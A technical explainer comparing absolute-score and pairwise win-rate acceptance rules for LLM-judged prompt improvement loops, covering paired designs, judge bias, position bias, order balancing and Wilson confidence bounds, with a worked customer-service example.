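# Accepting a Candidate by Pairwise Win Rate over the Current Best or by Absolute Score, with an LLM as Judge

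## What is being decided, and what are the two rules?

An automated improvement loop is a program that repeatedly changes a piece of text or code and keeps the changes that seem to help. It may change a prompt (the written instructions that steer a language model), a computer program, an essay, or an agent (a language model that uses tools and works through a task over many steps). Each round ends with a choice between the new version and the old one. When a task has right answers, as in arithmetic, a script can make that choice by comparing the output with them. A script can't check whether a reply to an annoyed customer is good, so developers often use a second language model, called the judge, to evaluate it.

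Research on such loops has focused mostly on better ways of proposing changes. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) identifies the acceptance step as the neglected weak point and says that nearly all loops keep a change whenever its score goes up. Developers who want something stricter usually consider two rules. In the first, the judge scores the new version alone against a written rubric, and the loop accepts it if the score reaches a set level. In the second, the judge sees the outputs of the new and current versions together, and the loop accepts the new version only if it wins so often that luck is an unlikely explanation.

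### The loop, step by step

Take an online shop that sells kitchen appliances and answers customer messages with a language model. The model works from a page of instructions on tone, the refund policy and when to call in a human. The shop wants a better page and sets up a loop to find one. The prompt now in use is the incumbent, and a round goes like this:

1. A proposer, usually another language model, writes a changed prompt, the candidate. Suppose it adds an instruction to state the refund deadline in the first sentence.
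2. The loop runs the candidate on a fixed set of items, here 200 past customer messages. It already has the incumbent's replies to the same messages on file, or generates them again.
3. The judge reads the replies. In absolute scoring it sees one reply at a time and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging it sees both replies to a message and picks the better one.
4. An acceptance rule turns the 200 judgements into a yes or a no. After a yes the candidate becomes the incumbent; after a no the loop discards it. Either way the next round starts from whichever prompt is now the incumbent.

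A false acceptance occurs when the loop takes a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. This wastes a round and also affects the next one, because the proposer builds its next candidate on the wrongly accepted prompt and the next comparison uses that prompt as its standard.

### Four acceptance rules

A is the incumbent, B is the candidate, and *n* is the number of items. S(A) and S(B) are their mean absolute scores. The paired score difference on each item is B's score minus A's, and D is the mean of those differences. W is the pairwise win rate, the share of items on which the judge prefers B's output when shown both, assuming for now that it never calls a tie. L(·) is the lower confidence bound, the lowest true value compatible with the sample at a chosen confidence level, often 95%. It is roughly the observed average minus a margin that shrinks as items are added.

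| Rule | Accept B when | In words |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Fixed bar | S(B) ≥ *t* | The candidate's mean score reaches a level *t* set in advance |
| (b) Higher mean | S(B) > S(A) | The candidate's mean score is above the incumbent's |
| (c) Bounded score difference | L(D) > 0 | The candidate's mean advantage in score is too large to put down to chance |
| (d) Bounded win rate | L(W) > ½ | The candidate wins more than half of the direct comparisons, by more than chance would explain |

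Some invented numbers show how the rules can give different verdicts on the same prompt, tested on the same 200 messages. Suppose the shop sets its bar at 7.5. The incumbent averages 7.1 and the candidate 7.3, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.6, and in direct comparison the judge prefers the candidate's reply on 108 of the 200 messages. The candidate fails rule (a), since 7.3 is below the bar, but passes rule (b). For rule (c), the mean difference is 0.2 and the 95% margin is about 0.19, so the lower bound is just above zero and the candidate passes. For rule (d), the win rate is 54% and the margin is nearly 6 points, so the lower bound is about 48% and the candidate fails.

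Rule (a) tests whether the candidate is good enough, while rules (b), (c) and (d) test whether it is better than the prompt the shop already has. Rule (a)'s fixed bar makes sense for a launch decision, where any prompt that meets the standard may go live and there may be no incumbent. In a loop meant to improve the prompt over time, a fixed bar can let the shop replace a better prompt with a worse one. For example, a candidate that averages 7.6 would clear the bar and replace an incumbent that averages 8.2.

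Rules (b) and (c) lie between the two designs that developers usually contrast. When both versions face the same items, the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so D = S(B) − S(A). Rule (b) is then D > 0, and rule (c) adds a safety margin to the same quantity. Rule (d) keeps the margin but has the judge look at two outputs together instead of one at a time. At least three things therefore change between (a) and (d): the standard, the margin and the form of the judgement. An experiment that compares a plain fixed bar with a bounded win rate cannot show which of these changes caused a difference in results. A developer could also add a margin to the fixed bar by requiring L(S(B)) ≥ *t*.

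A subtler difference between (c) and (d) is that a mean reflects how much better or worse each reply is, while a win rate only counts wins. Suppose the new prompt improves 120 replies by half a point each and worsens the other 80 by two points each. It wins 60% of the comparisons, with a lower bound of about 54%, so it passes rule (d). Its mean difference is −0.5, so it fails rule (c). If the worsened replies are the ones that give the wrong refund deadline, the shop should follow (c). But the mean is only as meaningful as the scale, so if the judge has no consistent standard for separating a two from a nine, the win rate may be the safer summary.

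Most recent statistical work on acceptance targets rule (b). *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) criticizes the "greedy" gate, which accepts any candidate with a positive score difference, as sensitive to sampling and execution randomness, and replaces it with a hypothesis test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compares the greedy gate with an exact paired test and with a rule that picks the best candidate on one half of the items and commits only if that candidate also beats the incumbent on the other half. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) and *SAGE* (2026) both run the two versions on the same tasks and count only the discordant items, those that one version solves and the other fails. *SAGE* accepts a candidate if the result passes a significance threshold or, equivalently, if a lower confidence bound on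 the candidate's share of the discordant items exceeds a break-even level, which is very nearly rule (d).

But a "win" in that work generally means the candidate solved a task and the incumbent did not. ZayxShawn notes that the same kind of test can take pairwise preferences as input, but demonstrates it only on questions with known answers. Rule (d) with a language model as judge therefore uses a calculation taken from a setting where the correct answers are known. Text optimisers that do rely on a judge's pairwise preference, such as *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) and *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replace the incumbent whenever the judge favours the candidate, with no confidence bound.

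The threshold can also differ from zero or one half. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, requires the lower bound on the main objective to reach a minimum worthwhile improvement, which excludes real but trivial gains. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* sets a lower threshold and accepts a candidate once the evidence rules out a loss larger than a small tolerance. In *SAGE*, the break-even level depends on the size of the loss from a newly failed task relative to the gain from a newly solved one. A shop that would lose more from one botched refund than it would gain from one friendlier reply has reason to require a win rate well above one half.

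### Sampling error and systematic judge error

An acceptance rule can go wrong in two separate ways. The first is sampling error. The 200 messages are a sample, and another 200 would have given a somewhat different D and W. This error is as likely to raise the values as to lower them, and it shrinks as more messages are added.

ZayxShawn's experiments come close to isolating it. Small language models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) answered arithmetic and science questions under a system prompt that a loop kept editing. A script graded the answers against known solutions, so no judge was involved. In one setting, the models answered with some randomness, as deployed models do, and no real improvement was available. The greedy rule, "keep it if the score went up", still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On fresh questions that the loop had never used, between 72% and 100% of the accepted edits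 brought no gain, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The fresh set for the main arithmetic task held only 120 questions, so the labels on individual edits are a little noisy, but 13 acceptances is a large number when no real improvement was available. In the same setting, a sequential paired test accepted almost nothing.

Systematic judge error is a consistent preference for something other than quality. If the judge likes long replies and the new prompt makes replies longer, the candidate collects wins for length on every batch of messages the shop cares to try. Lonkar puts the relation in one line. The difference that the judge measures on average equals the true difference plus a bias term:

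measured difference = true difference + *b*

Lonkar uses "true" difference to mean the difference according to a trusted reference procedure, such as a panel of human reviewers with a fixed protocol. A lower confidence bound applies to the left-hand side. As items are added, the bound approaches the true difference plus *b*, so if *b* is large enough, the bound ends up above zero for a candidate that does harm.

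Lonkar's simulation shows how completely such a gate can fail. It used no real agent, only 3,000 simulated campaigns per condition with ten candidates each. Versions were scored from 0 to 1, and each candidate had an even chance of being truly better than the incumbent by 0.25 or truly worse by 0.10. To pass, a candidate needed a lower confidence bound of at least 0.05 on its improvement. When the simulated evaluator overrated candidates by 0.25, harmful ones looked 0.15 better than the incumbent, and a gate that relied on the confidence bound alone let at least one through in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. The result was the same with 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 items per candidate. The three exceptions are explained by the fact that about one campaign in 1,024, or roughly three in 3,000, contains no harmful candidate. When the evaluator overrated candidates by only 0.10, the harmful ones looked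 equal to the incumbent and none passed. The bias lets a harmful candidate through once it exceeds the gap between the candidate's true effect and the threshold.

The same thing happens with a win rate. Suppose two prompts are equally good, but the judge's bias toward length gives the one that produces longer answers 58% of the comparisons. The lower bound is about 52% with 200 items and about 56% with 2,000. The extra 1,800 judgements make the shop more confident in an improvement that does not exist.

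Checking the judge against something else does help. In Lonkar's scheme, both the judge and a reference procedure score a separate sample, and the gate subtracts the largest discrepancy compatible with that sample before it decides. In the simulation, this version accepted no harmful candidate under any condition. With 5,000 items it also rejected between a quarter and a half of the good candidates, but this loss disappeared at 20,000. On Lonkar's formula, with the simulation's settings, a shop with 200 replies scored by both would have to allow for sampling error of about 0.44 in its estimate of the discrepancy, which is larger than any effect in the simulation. The formula is deliberately conservative and a sharper one would require a smaller allowance, but the order of magnitude explains why few loops do this. The check also can't correct a bias that the reference shares with the judge,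 such as human reviewers' own preference for long replies.

### The precedent in game-playing programs

Programs that play board games had faced the same decision years earlier. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind published in 2017, learned from games that its best version so far played against itself. At regular intervals, the system matched the newest version against that best version over 400 games, and the newcomer took over only if it won more than 55% of them. The 5-point margin was meant to avoid selecting on noise. A newcomer of equal strength would win more than 55% about one time in fifty, so the threshold works as a fixed-size version of rule (d) at roughly 98% confidence.

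AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, dropped the test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that is updated continually, with the latest version always used to generate games. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The two systems differed in other ways, so the match shows that a strong player could emerge without the test, but not that the test was useless. Dropping the test would probably work less well for prompts. Each update to AlphaZero's network was a small step in a direction suggested by game results, and later games could correct a bad one. Rewriting a prompt is a larger change, and if the acceptance rule lets a bad rewrite through, the rest of the loop may not correct it.

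Other Go and chess programs kept a gate but used different thresholds. KataGo, the program in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), requires a new network to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current network. An equally strong network passes 53% of the time, so this gate is the head-to-head counterpart of rule (b) and is useful mainly for rejecting networks that are clearly worse. *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (West, Maire and colleagues, 2019) uses almost exactly rule (d) for one of its players. A challenger plays the current best until the 95% confidence interval for its win rate lies entirely above or entirely below 0.5. If the interval narrows to less than 0.1 before either happens, the current best stays. West and colleagues concede that stopping this way does not give exactly 95% confidence, but they consider it good enough for their purpose.

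The most thorough example is Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that volunteers improve patch by patch. According to *Creating my first test*, an ordinary patch that affects play must pass a match test in fast games, with ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, and then a second test in games six times as long. *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the method, a generalised sequential probability ratio test. It keeps a running tally of how much better the results fit "this patch helps by a stated amount" than "this patch does not help", and stops when the tally reaches an upper or lower limit. The usual limits of ±2.94 correspond to error rates of about 5% in each direction. Patches that only simplify the code face looser bounds, because a shorter program of equal strength is already a gain. Before merging a patch that passes, human maintainers decide whether its benefit justifies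 the added complexity.

Confirming a small gain can take hundreds of thousands of games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026) records a patch from May 2026 that passed its fast test after 434,784 games, with 111,417 wins, 110,528 losses and the rest draws. It won only 889 more games than it lost, for a score of about 50.1%. Such small gains add up. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo scale, the standard rating scale for chess, and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost.

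Much of this carries over to a loop with a language model as judge, but the game result does not. In Silver and colleagues' system, the rules of the game score the final position, and winning by those rules is what the programmers want. No other quality of a move, such as its style, affects the score. The shop wants customers to get their refunds without having to write again, and the judge's preference is a stand-in for that. In Lonkar's equation, *b* is therefore zero by construction when the aim is to beat the incumbent at Go, but unknown when the aim is to help customers. The closest problem in chess is a patch that helps in ten-second games but not in longer ones, and Stockfish deals with it by testing again under conditions closer to the ones that matter. The shop's equivalent would be to follow up on what happened to real customers, but that is slow, and an automated loop exists largely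 to avoid it.

A game-playing program can also generate new games for each test, limited only by its developers' computing power. The shop has 200 messages and must reuse them for every candidate unless it collects more.

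## Where does the noise come from, and how much does each rule cancel?

The shop has only 200 test messages, so it needs to learn as much as it can from each one. How much it learns depends on whether both prompts answer the same messages and whether the judge scores each reply alone or compares two. Developers often make these two choices together. Using the same messages for both prompts helps a lot and requires nothing extra. Asking the judge to compare replies directly helps only if the judge is noticeably more consistent when comparing than when scoring.

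### The gain from shared items

Suppose that the judge's score for version *v* on item *i* is a sum of three parts:

score = *q*(*v*) + *d*(*i*) + *e*(*v*, *i*)

Here *q* is the quality of the version, *d* is how easy the item is to answer well, and *e* is judge noise, which varies when the judge scores the same reply again. For example, almost any prompt will score high on a question about the width of an oven and low on a furious message about a third failed delivery. The standard deviation of *d* across items is τ, and the standard deviation of *e* is σ.

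If the shop tests the incumbent on one batch of *n* messages and the candidate on another, the gap between their mean scores includes the luck of both batches:

variance = 2(τ² + σ²) / *n*

If both versions answer the same messages, *d* appears once in each score and cancels in the subtraction:

variance = 2σ² / *n*

Suppose the item spread τ is 1.0, the judge noise σ is 0.5, the true gap between the prompts is 0.1, and each prompt is scored on 200 messages. With separate batches, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(2 × 1.25 / 200) = 0.112, which is larger than the gap. With shared messages, it is √(2 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.05, half the gap. Under rule (b), which accepts any candidate with a higher mean, the shop would choose the better prompt about 81% of the time with separate batches and 98% of the time with shared messages. With separate batches, it would need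 1,000 messages per prompt to reach a standard error of 0.05.

The shop can get this gain without a pairwise prompt by having the judge score each reply separately and then subtracting the two scores for each message. Rules (b), (c) and (d) all benefit from cancelling item difficulty, so that benefit is no reason to prefer (d) to (c).

Rule (a) gets no such benefit, because it has no incumbent score to subtract. In the example, the standard error of the candidate's mean is 0.079, and four-fifths of its variance comes from the choice of messages. Reusing the same messages keeps the error from that choice constant across rounds, but the bar is then too high or too low by the same unknown amount each time. Whether a candidate clears a fixed bar also depends on how generous the judge is. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, Mistral-Large-3 gave a set of outputs an average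 faithfulness score of 0.898, and GPT-4o Mini gave the same outputs 0.823. With a bar at 0.85, they would pass under the first judge and fail under the second. A judge's general generosity cancels in a paired score difference, just as item difficulty does.

The formula leaves out some of the variation between real prompts. The true gap between two versions varies from item to item, because an instruction to open with the refund deadline may improve replies about refunds but clutter replies about oven widths. The model that writes the replies also produces a different reply each time it runs. Neither kind of variation cancels when both versions are tested on the same items.

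Measurements on standard benchmarks accordingly show a smaller gain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models on tasks with right answers. The variance of the paired difference was typically about equal to the variance of one model's own result. Without pairing it would be twice that, so pairing roughly halved the variance, compared with a fivefold reduction in the shop example. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing lowered the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 11 percentage points to 8. Averaging over several answers to each problem lowered it further, to between 2 and 4 points, because the randomness of the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions.

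Wang expects larger gains for closely related versions, and two prompts for the same model are more alike than two models. But the data contain no judge scores, so we can only guess how well the figures apply to customer replies. They do suggest that the shop should generate several replies per message before it attributes a noisy result to the judge.

### What a win-or-loss verdict leaves out

If the judge makes a pairwise choice by scoring both replies and picking the one with the higher score, its verdict leaves out the difference between the scores. A short calculation shows how much information this loses.

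Let δ be the true gap and *s* the standard deviation of the paired score difference on a single item, which is √2 × 0.5 = 0.71 in the example. If the noise is Gaussian, the candidate wins an item with probability

P(win) = Φ(δ/*s*) ≈ ½ + δ / (*s*√(2π))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the approximation holds for small gaps. The standard error of a win rate near one half is 1/(2√*n*). Dividing each signal by its own standard error gives:

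mean score difference: √*n* × δ/*s*

win rate: √*n* × δ/*s* × √(2/π)

The factor √(2/π) is about 0.80. Since the number of items needed depends on the square of this factor, a bare verdict keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the score difference. In the example, the expected win rate is 55.6% with a standard error of 3.5 points. That is 1.6 standard errors above 50%, whereas the score difference is 2 standard errors above zero. The shop would need verdicts on 314 messages to get as much information as it gets from scores on 200.

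Statisticians have long known this figure as the efficiency of the sign test, which uses only the sign of each difference. Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Nonparametric e-tests of symmetry*, obtain the same value for tests built on e-values, a newer alternative to p-values. The figure depends on the Gaussian assumption. If the judge occasionally gives a good reply a one out of ten, each such error lowers the candidate's mean considerably but takes away only one win. If the differences instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the win rate carries twice as much information as the mean.

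Asking the judge whether a reply is slightly or clearly better, and using a test that ranks these margins, avoids some of the loss. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) estimates that detecting a small edge between two models would take about 930 items with such graded verdicts, against 1,143 with plain wins and losses. In *RankJudge* (2026), when judges scored good and deliberately flawed conversations separately, the average gap exceeded 4 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell below 1 point for the three weakest judges. Naming only a winner hides the size of these gaps, but pairwise verdicts still separated strong judges from weak ones better than scores did.

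A language model can compare two replies without scoring them first, and its direct comparison may be less noisy than the difference between two scores. For the win rate to be as informative as the mean score difference, the noise of a direct comparison, σ_c, can be at most 0.80 times the noise of a score difference, √2σ. In the example, σ_c can be at most 0.56, compared with 0.71 for a score difference.

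*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) gives a looser condition, that σ_c be less than √2σ. That condition is correct for picking the winner of a single pair, where only which score is higher matters. An acceptance rule averages over many pairs, so the size of each score difference also matters. A judge with a comparison noise of 0.65 would pick the better reply to each message more reliably by comparing than by scoring, but comparing would still give the shop a weaker test over all 200 messages.

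Twenty percent is also a minimum. Suppose the true gap varies across items with standard deviation *h*. That variation affects both methods, so a steadier comparison removes a smaller share of the total. The break-even point becomes

σ_c² = (2/π) × 2σ² − (1 − 2/π) × *h*²

When *h* is 0.5, pairwise comparison must be about a third less noisy than absolute scoring to perform as well. When *h* is above 0.94, even a noise-free comparison performs worse, because most of the variation then comes from real differences in quality, and a win rate ignores the size of those differences while scores include it. Pairwise judging is therefore better suited to a small edit that changes every reply in a similar way than to one that greatly improves a few replies and leaves the rest unchanged.

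### Is direct comparison less noisy in practice?

A judge that scores replies in separate calls may treat a 7 as ordinary in one call and generous in the next. Showing it both replies in one call avoids this because it applies the same standard to both. It can also detect differences too small to move a score from 7 to 8, such as one reply naming the refund deadline and the other omitting it.

People do seem to work this way. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers, who either estimated numbers or said which of two was larger. The researchers then converted the estimates into comparisons and counted errors. For distances between cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and converted estimates 46%. For areas of circles, the figures were 6% and 18%. For ratings of advertising taglines,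 the task most like judging text, they were almost the same, at 29% and 31%, and "error" there meant only disagreement among workers, since taglines have no right answer.

If people compared by estimating and subtracting, the two error rates should have matched. A one-bit answer still carries less information than a score, and Shah and colleagues recommend measuring both kinds of noise on a few cases with known answers before choosing. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that, as measurements accumulate, the error of both methods falls at the same rate, so the choice depends on the noise levels and the range of qualities, not the sample size. This is in tension with Zhao and colleagues' claim that comparison needs only on the order of 1/ε samples to reach a ranking error of ε, while scoring needs 1/ε². Their claim concerns learning to rank in general. For an acceptance test,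 the calculation above gives both methods the same √*n* factor.

The evidence for language models is mixed. Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B-Instruct to judge creative writing that experts had rated from 1 to 5, and estimated that ranking by scores was 4.5 times as noisy as direct comparison. But this is little evidence about either method, because the model judged poorly with both. Its scores explained only 0.3% of the variation in the experts' ratings, and the calculation divides by that very weak relationship, which greatly inflates the noise estimate. In direct comparisons, the model chose the better text 55% of the time when the experts' ratings differed by one point and 56% when they differed by four. Using the four-point pairs lowers the ratio from 4.5 to about 1.4.

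The evidence for direct comparison is clearer with a stronger judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs, both by scoring each candidate separately and by comparing the two directly. Separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs and direct verdicts on 3.9%, so direct comparison recovered distinctions that the coarse scores had hidden.

By contrast, *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference in how well pairwise comparison and absolute scoring agreed with human labels. In one setting, Qwen 2.5 72B did clearly better by scoring, with an agreement of 0.353 against 0.245 by comparing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study reduced each pair of scores to a winner before measuring agreement, which discarded the size of the difference. An acceptance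 test can use that size, so scoring has an advantage there if the two methods are equally good at picking winners.

A judge may also pick a winner between two replies that it would score almost equally. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models the same pairwise question 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The replies were close in quality, as a candidate's and an incumbent's usually are. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on the same question, and for 28% of the questions more than a fifth did. When the same judges scored the replies separately, the average difference in score was between 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale and was not statistically significant.

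Yagubyan interprets this as forced choice exaggerating weak or absent differences. It could equally mean that comparison picks up small real differences that scores miss. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because no one established which replies were better. Random choices by the judge are fairly harmless to a win rate, since they average out at 50% and only add noise, so systematic judge error is the greater danger.

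### Noise that more items cannot remove

The most detailed comparison of the two methods comes from Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. In the main experiment, nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models, each in three prompt configurations) from 0 to 5, three times each. The questions came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set that Anand had selected because systems answered its questions differently. With about 350,000 judgements, Anand could split the variation in scores into parts. In terms of the shop, they are:

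| Source of variation | Example | Effect on a comparison of two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Some messages are easy | Cancels |
| Judge | One judge is generous to everyone | Cancels |
| Item and judge | One judge is strict on delivery complaints | Cancels |
| System and item | The new prompt helps only with refunds | Shrinks with more items |
| System and judge | One judge likes the new prompt's brisk tone | Shrinks only with more judges |
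| All three together, and rerun noise | A judge misreads one reply | Shrinks with more items or more judges |

With a single judge, the system-by-judge part of the noise acts as systematic judge error, and a confidence bound calculated from items alone does not include it. In Anand's data, the usual method of resampling items gave margins that were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

Anand measures reliability as the share of variance in the results that reflects differences between systems:

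reliability = V(system) / (V(system) + V(error))

With one judge and unlimited items, the only error left is the system-by-judge part, so reliability can't rise above

ceiling = V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × judge))

A common convention is to require at least 0.8. The table gives the ceilings for absolute scoring, first with all nine judges and then with the six current ones, which exclude a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. The last column gives the smallest difference between two systems, in points on the 0–5 scale, that one of the nine judges could reliably detect with 30 items.

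| Items | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 0.63 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 0.58 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1.24 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 0.71 |

Even with unlimited items, the smallest detectable differences would fall only to between 0.40 and 1.09 points. The median improvement was 0.28 points across the 60 published comparisons that Anand could convert to the same scale.

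In the pairwise test, four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items, twice in each order. The ceiling rose to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1). The judges agreed almost completely on how often each system beat the baseline, even though they had disagreed on how many points it deserved. Anand concludes that the low ceilings come from rubric scoring, not from using language models as judges.

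The pairwise advantage is probably real but smaller than it looks. Anand compares a pairwise ceiling of 0.986 with pointwise ceilings of "0.600–0.798", a range that leaves out three of the four results for current judges. The highest of the three is 0.929, just below the pairwise interval. When Anand dropped the 2023 models from the pairwise test, the ceiling was still 0.954 to 0.974, but the interval around 0.954 began at 0.824, below three of the pointwise ceilings for current judges. Replacing the generic 0–5 rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, a ten-point scale and reference answers also raised that benchmark's pointwise ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data. Part of the pairwise advantage may therefore come from comparing a clear question with a poor scoring rubric.

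The wide spread of Anand's systems is a more serious limit for an improvement loop. After Anand removed incomplete data, the pairwise result rested on 11 systems, with models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini and win rates against the baseline from 10% to 87%. A wide spread raises any ceiling of this kind because V(system) is in the numerator. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) illustrates the general point with a reliability of 0.52 that even an error-free scorer would have produced, because the set of responses largely determined it. An incumbent and a candidate that differ by one instruction are much closer together than Anand's systems. If the win rates had varied by 5 points instead of 28, with the same disagreement between judges, the pairwise ceiling would have been about 0.69.

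The smallest detectable difference avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how far apart the systems are. For pairwise judging with one judge, Anand puts it at 19.1 percentage points of win rate with 30 items, 10.1 with 500 and 9.8 with 805. A second judge lowers the last two figures to 7.5 and 7.1. So a method with a ceiling of 0.986 can't reliably detect the four-point edge the shop's candidate had with 108 wins out of 200.

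These figures refer to the difference between two systems' win rates against a baseline, but the shop would compare the candidate directly with the incumbent. With one win rate to estimate instead of two, the same noise would give figures lower by a factor of about 1.4. A fixed baseline also wastes comparisons. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared 22 models through a common opponent, two models received the same verdict on between 39% and 55% of the items, depending on the opponent, so those items couldn't separate them. They advise against this indirect comparison when a natural baseline exists, and in an improvement loop the incumbent is one.

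Only adding judges shrinks the system-by-judge part of the noise, so a second judge can help more than many extra messages. On MT-Bench with its own instructions, two judges with 30 items were as reliable as one judge with 77. Asking the same judge again helps less, because in *MÖVE*, scores for the same output varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge. Some of the variation between judges arises because some give higher scores overall, which cancels in a comparison. A second judge from another developer is better still, since in Anand's test of open-weight judges, disagreement was about twice as large across model families as within them.

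But extra judges reveal only the biases they don't share. If every judge favors long answers, that bias counts as a difference between systems and makes the reliability look higher. On the three public benchmarks, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, warn that judges with similar training may agree for the same wrong reason. On their Chatbot Arena data, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong about 34% of the time.

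### The first-position advantage and order balancing

Pairwise judging adds a source of error that scoring one answer at a time doesn't have, which is the order in which the judge sees the two answers. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first than when the judge saw it second. That is more than the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons, which was 7.0 points.

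Suppose the shop's loop always puts the candidate's reply first, which is an easy mistake to make. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would then win about 54.3% of the comparisons (50% plus half of the 8.6 points). Rule (d) at 95% confidence should accept such a candidate 5% of the time, but would accept it about a third of the time with 200 items, about 86% of the time with 1,000 and almost always with 2,000. If the loop always puts the candidate second, a candidate that deserves to win 54% of the comparisons will win about half, and the loop will usually reject it.

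Subtracting a flat 4.3 points wouldn't fix this, because the advantage varied across Anand's systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. It also varies between judges, and its direction can change. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that on a summarisation task Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer, GPT-4o mini moderately favoured it and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly neutral. In Yagubyan's experiment, however, GPT-4o mini preferred the first reply on 21 of 29 questions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. Anand's systems were far apart in quality, so 8.6 points may be an underestimate for a candidate and its incumbent.

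Absolute scoring has a milder version of the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that the order in which a rubric lists its criteria and possible scores affects the result. But if the shop uses the same rubric for both versions, most of that effect should cancel in the paired score difference.

The standard remedy is order balancing, in which the judge sees each pair twice, with each reply first once. *DIAL* (2026) and Ba and colleagues both treat order as a separate term in a statistical model of the verdict, and a simple model of that kind explains why balancing works. Let β be the push toward whichever reply comes first, in the same units as the true gap δ:

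P(candidate wins when first) = Φ((δ + β)/σ_c)

P(candidate wins when second) = Φ((δ − β)/σ_c)

If the versions are equally good, δ is zero and the two probabilities add up to 1, so the candidate's average win rate is 50% whatever the size or direction of the judge's position bias. Putting the candidate first on a random half of the messages also brings an equal candidate's expected win rate to 50%. This needs only one judge call per message, but it doesn't show which verdicts depended on the order. Only 15.9% of the papers with a judged comparison in Anand's audit controlled the order.

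Balancing removes the bias, but some information is still lost. If a judge picks the first of two equally good replies 90% of the time, most pairs produce one win for each side, and the balanced verdicts carry a little over half the information that an unbiased judge's would. When the bias is as small as the average in Anand's test, the loss is negligible.

The second verdict on each message also adds information. At best, when the errors in the two verdicts are independent, balancing doubles the information from 64% to 127% of what one score difference provides, for the same two judge calls. Head-to-head judging could then be about 13% noisier than the difference between two scores and still provide as much information. But the same judge reading the same two replies will often repeat its mistakes, so the true figure lies between 64% and 127%. For the same reason, the shop should calculate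 its confidence bound from 200 message averages, not 400 separate verdicts. If it has kept the incumbent's scores from an earlier round, absolute scoring needs only one new call per message, while a balanced comparison needs two.

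## How far above one half must the win rate be?

Suppose the shop tests two candidates, and each wins 58% of its comparisons with the incumbent, the first 58 of 100 and the second 116 of 200. At 95% confidence, rule (d) rejects the first because its lower bound is 0.498, and accepts the second because its lower bound is 0.522. Both verdicts assume that a candidate no better than the incumbent would win half of the time. With a biased judge it may win more often, and then the second candidate may have to be rejected too.

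### The lower bound on a win rate

Let p̂ be the observed win rate on *n* items and *p* the true one, meaning the rate the same judge would produce on an unlimited supply of similar items. The observed rate varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and in 5% of samples it exceeds *p* by more than 1.645 of these. The Wilson lower bound is the value of *p* that puts the observed rate exactly at that limit:

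p̂ − *p* = *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *z* = 1.645

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its smaller root is the bound:

L = [p̂ + *z*²/(2*n*) − *z*√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 58 wins in 100, this is (0.58 + 0.0135 − 0.0823)/1.0271 = 0.498. For 116 in 200, it is (0.58 + 0.0068 − 0.0578)/1.0135 = 0.522.

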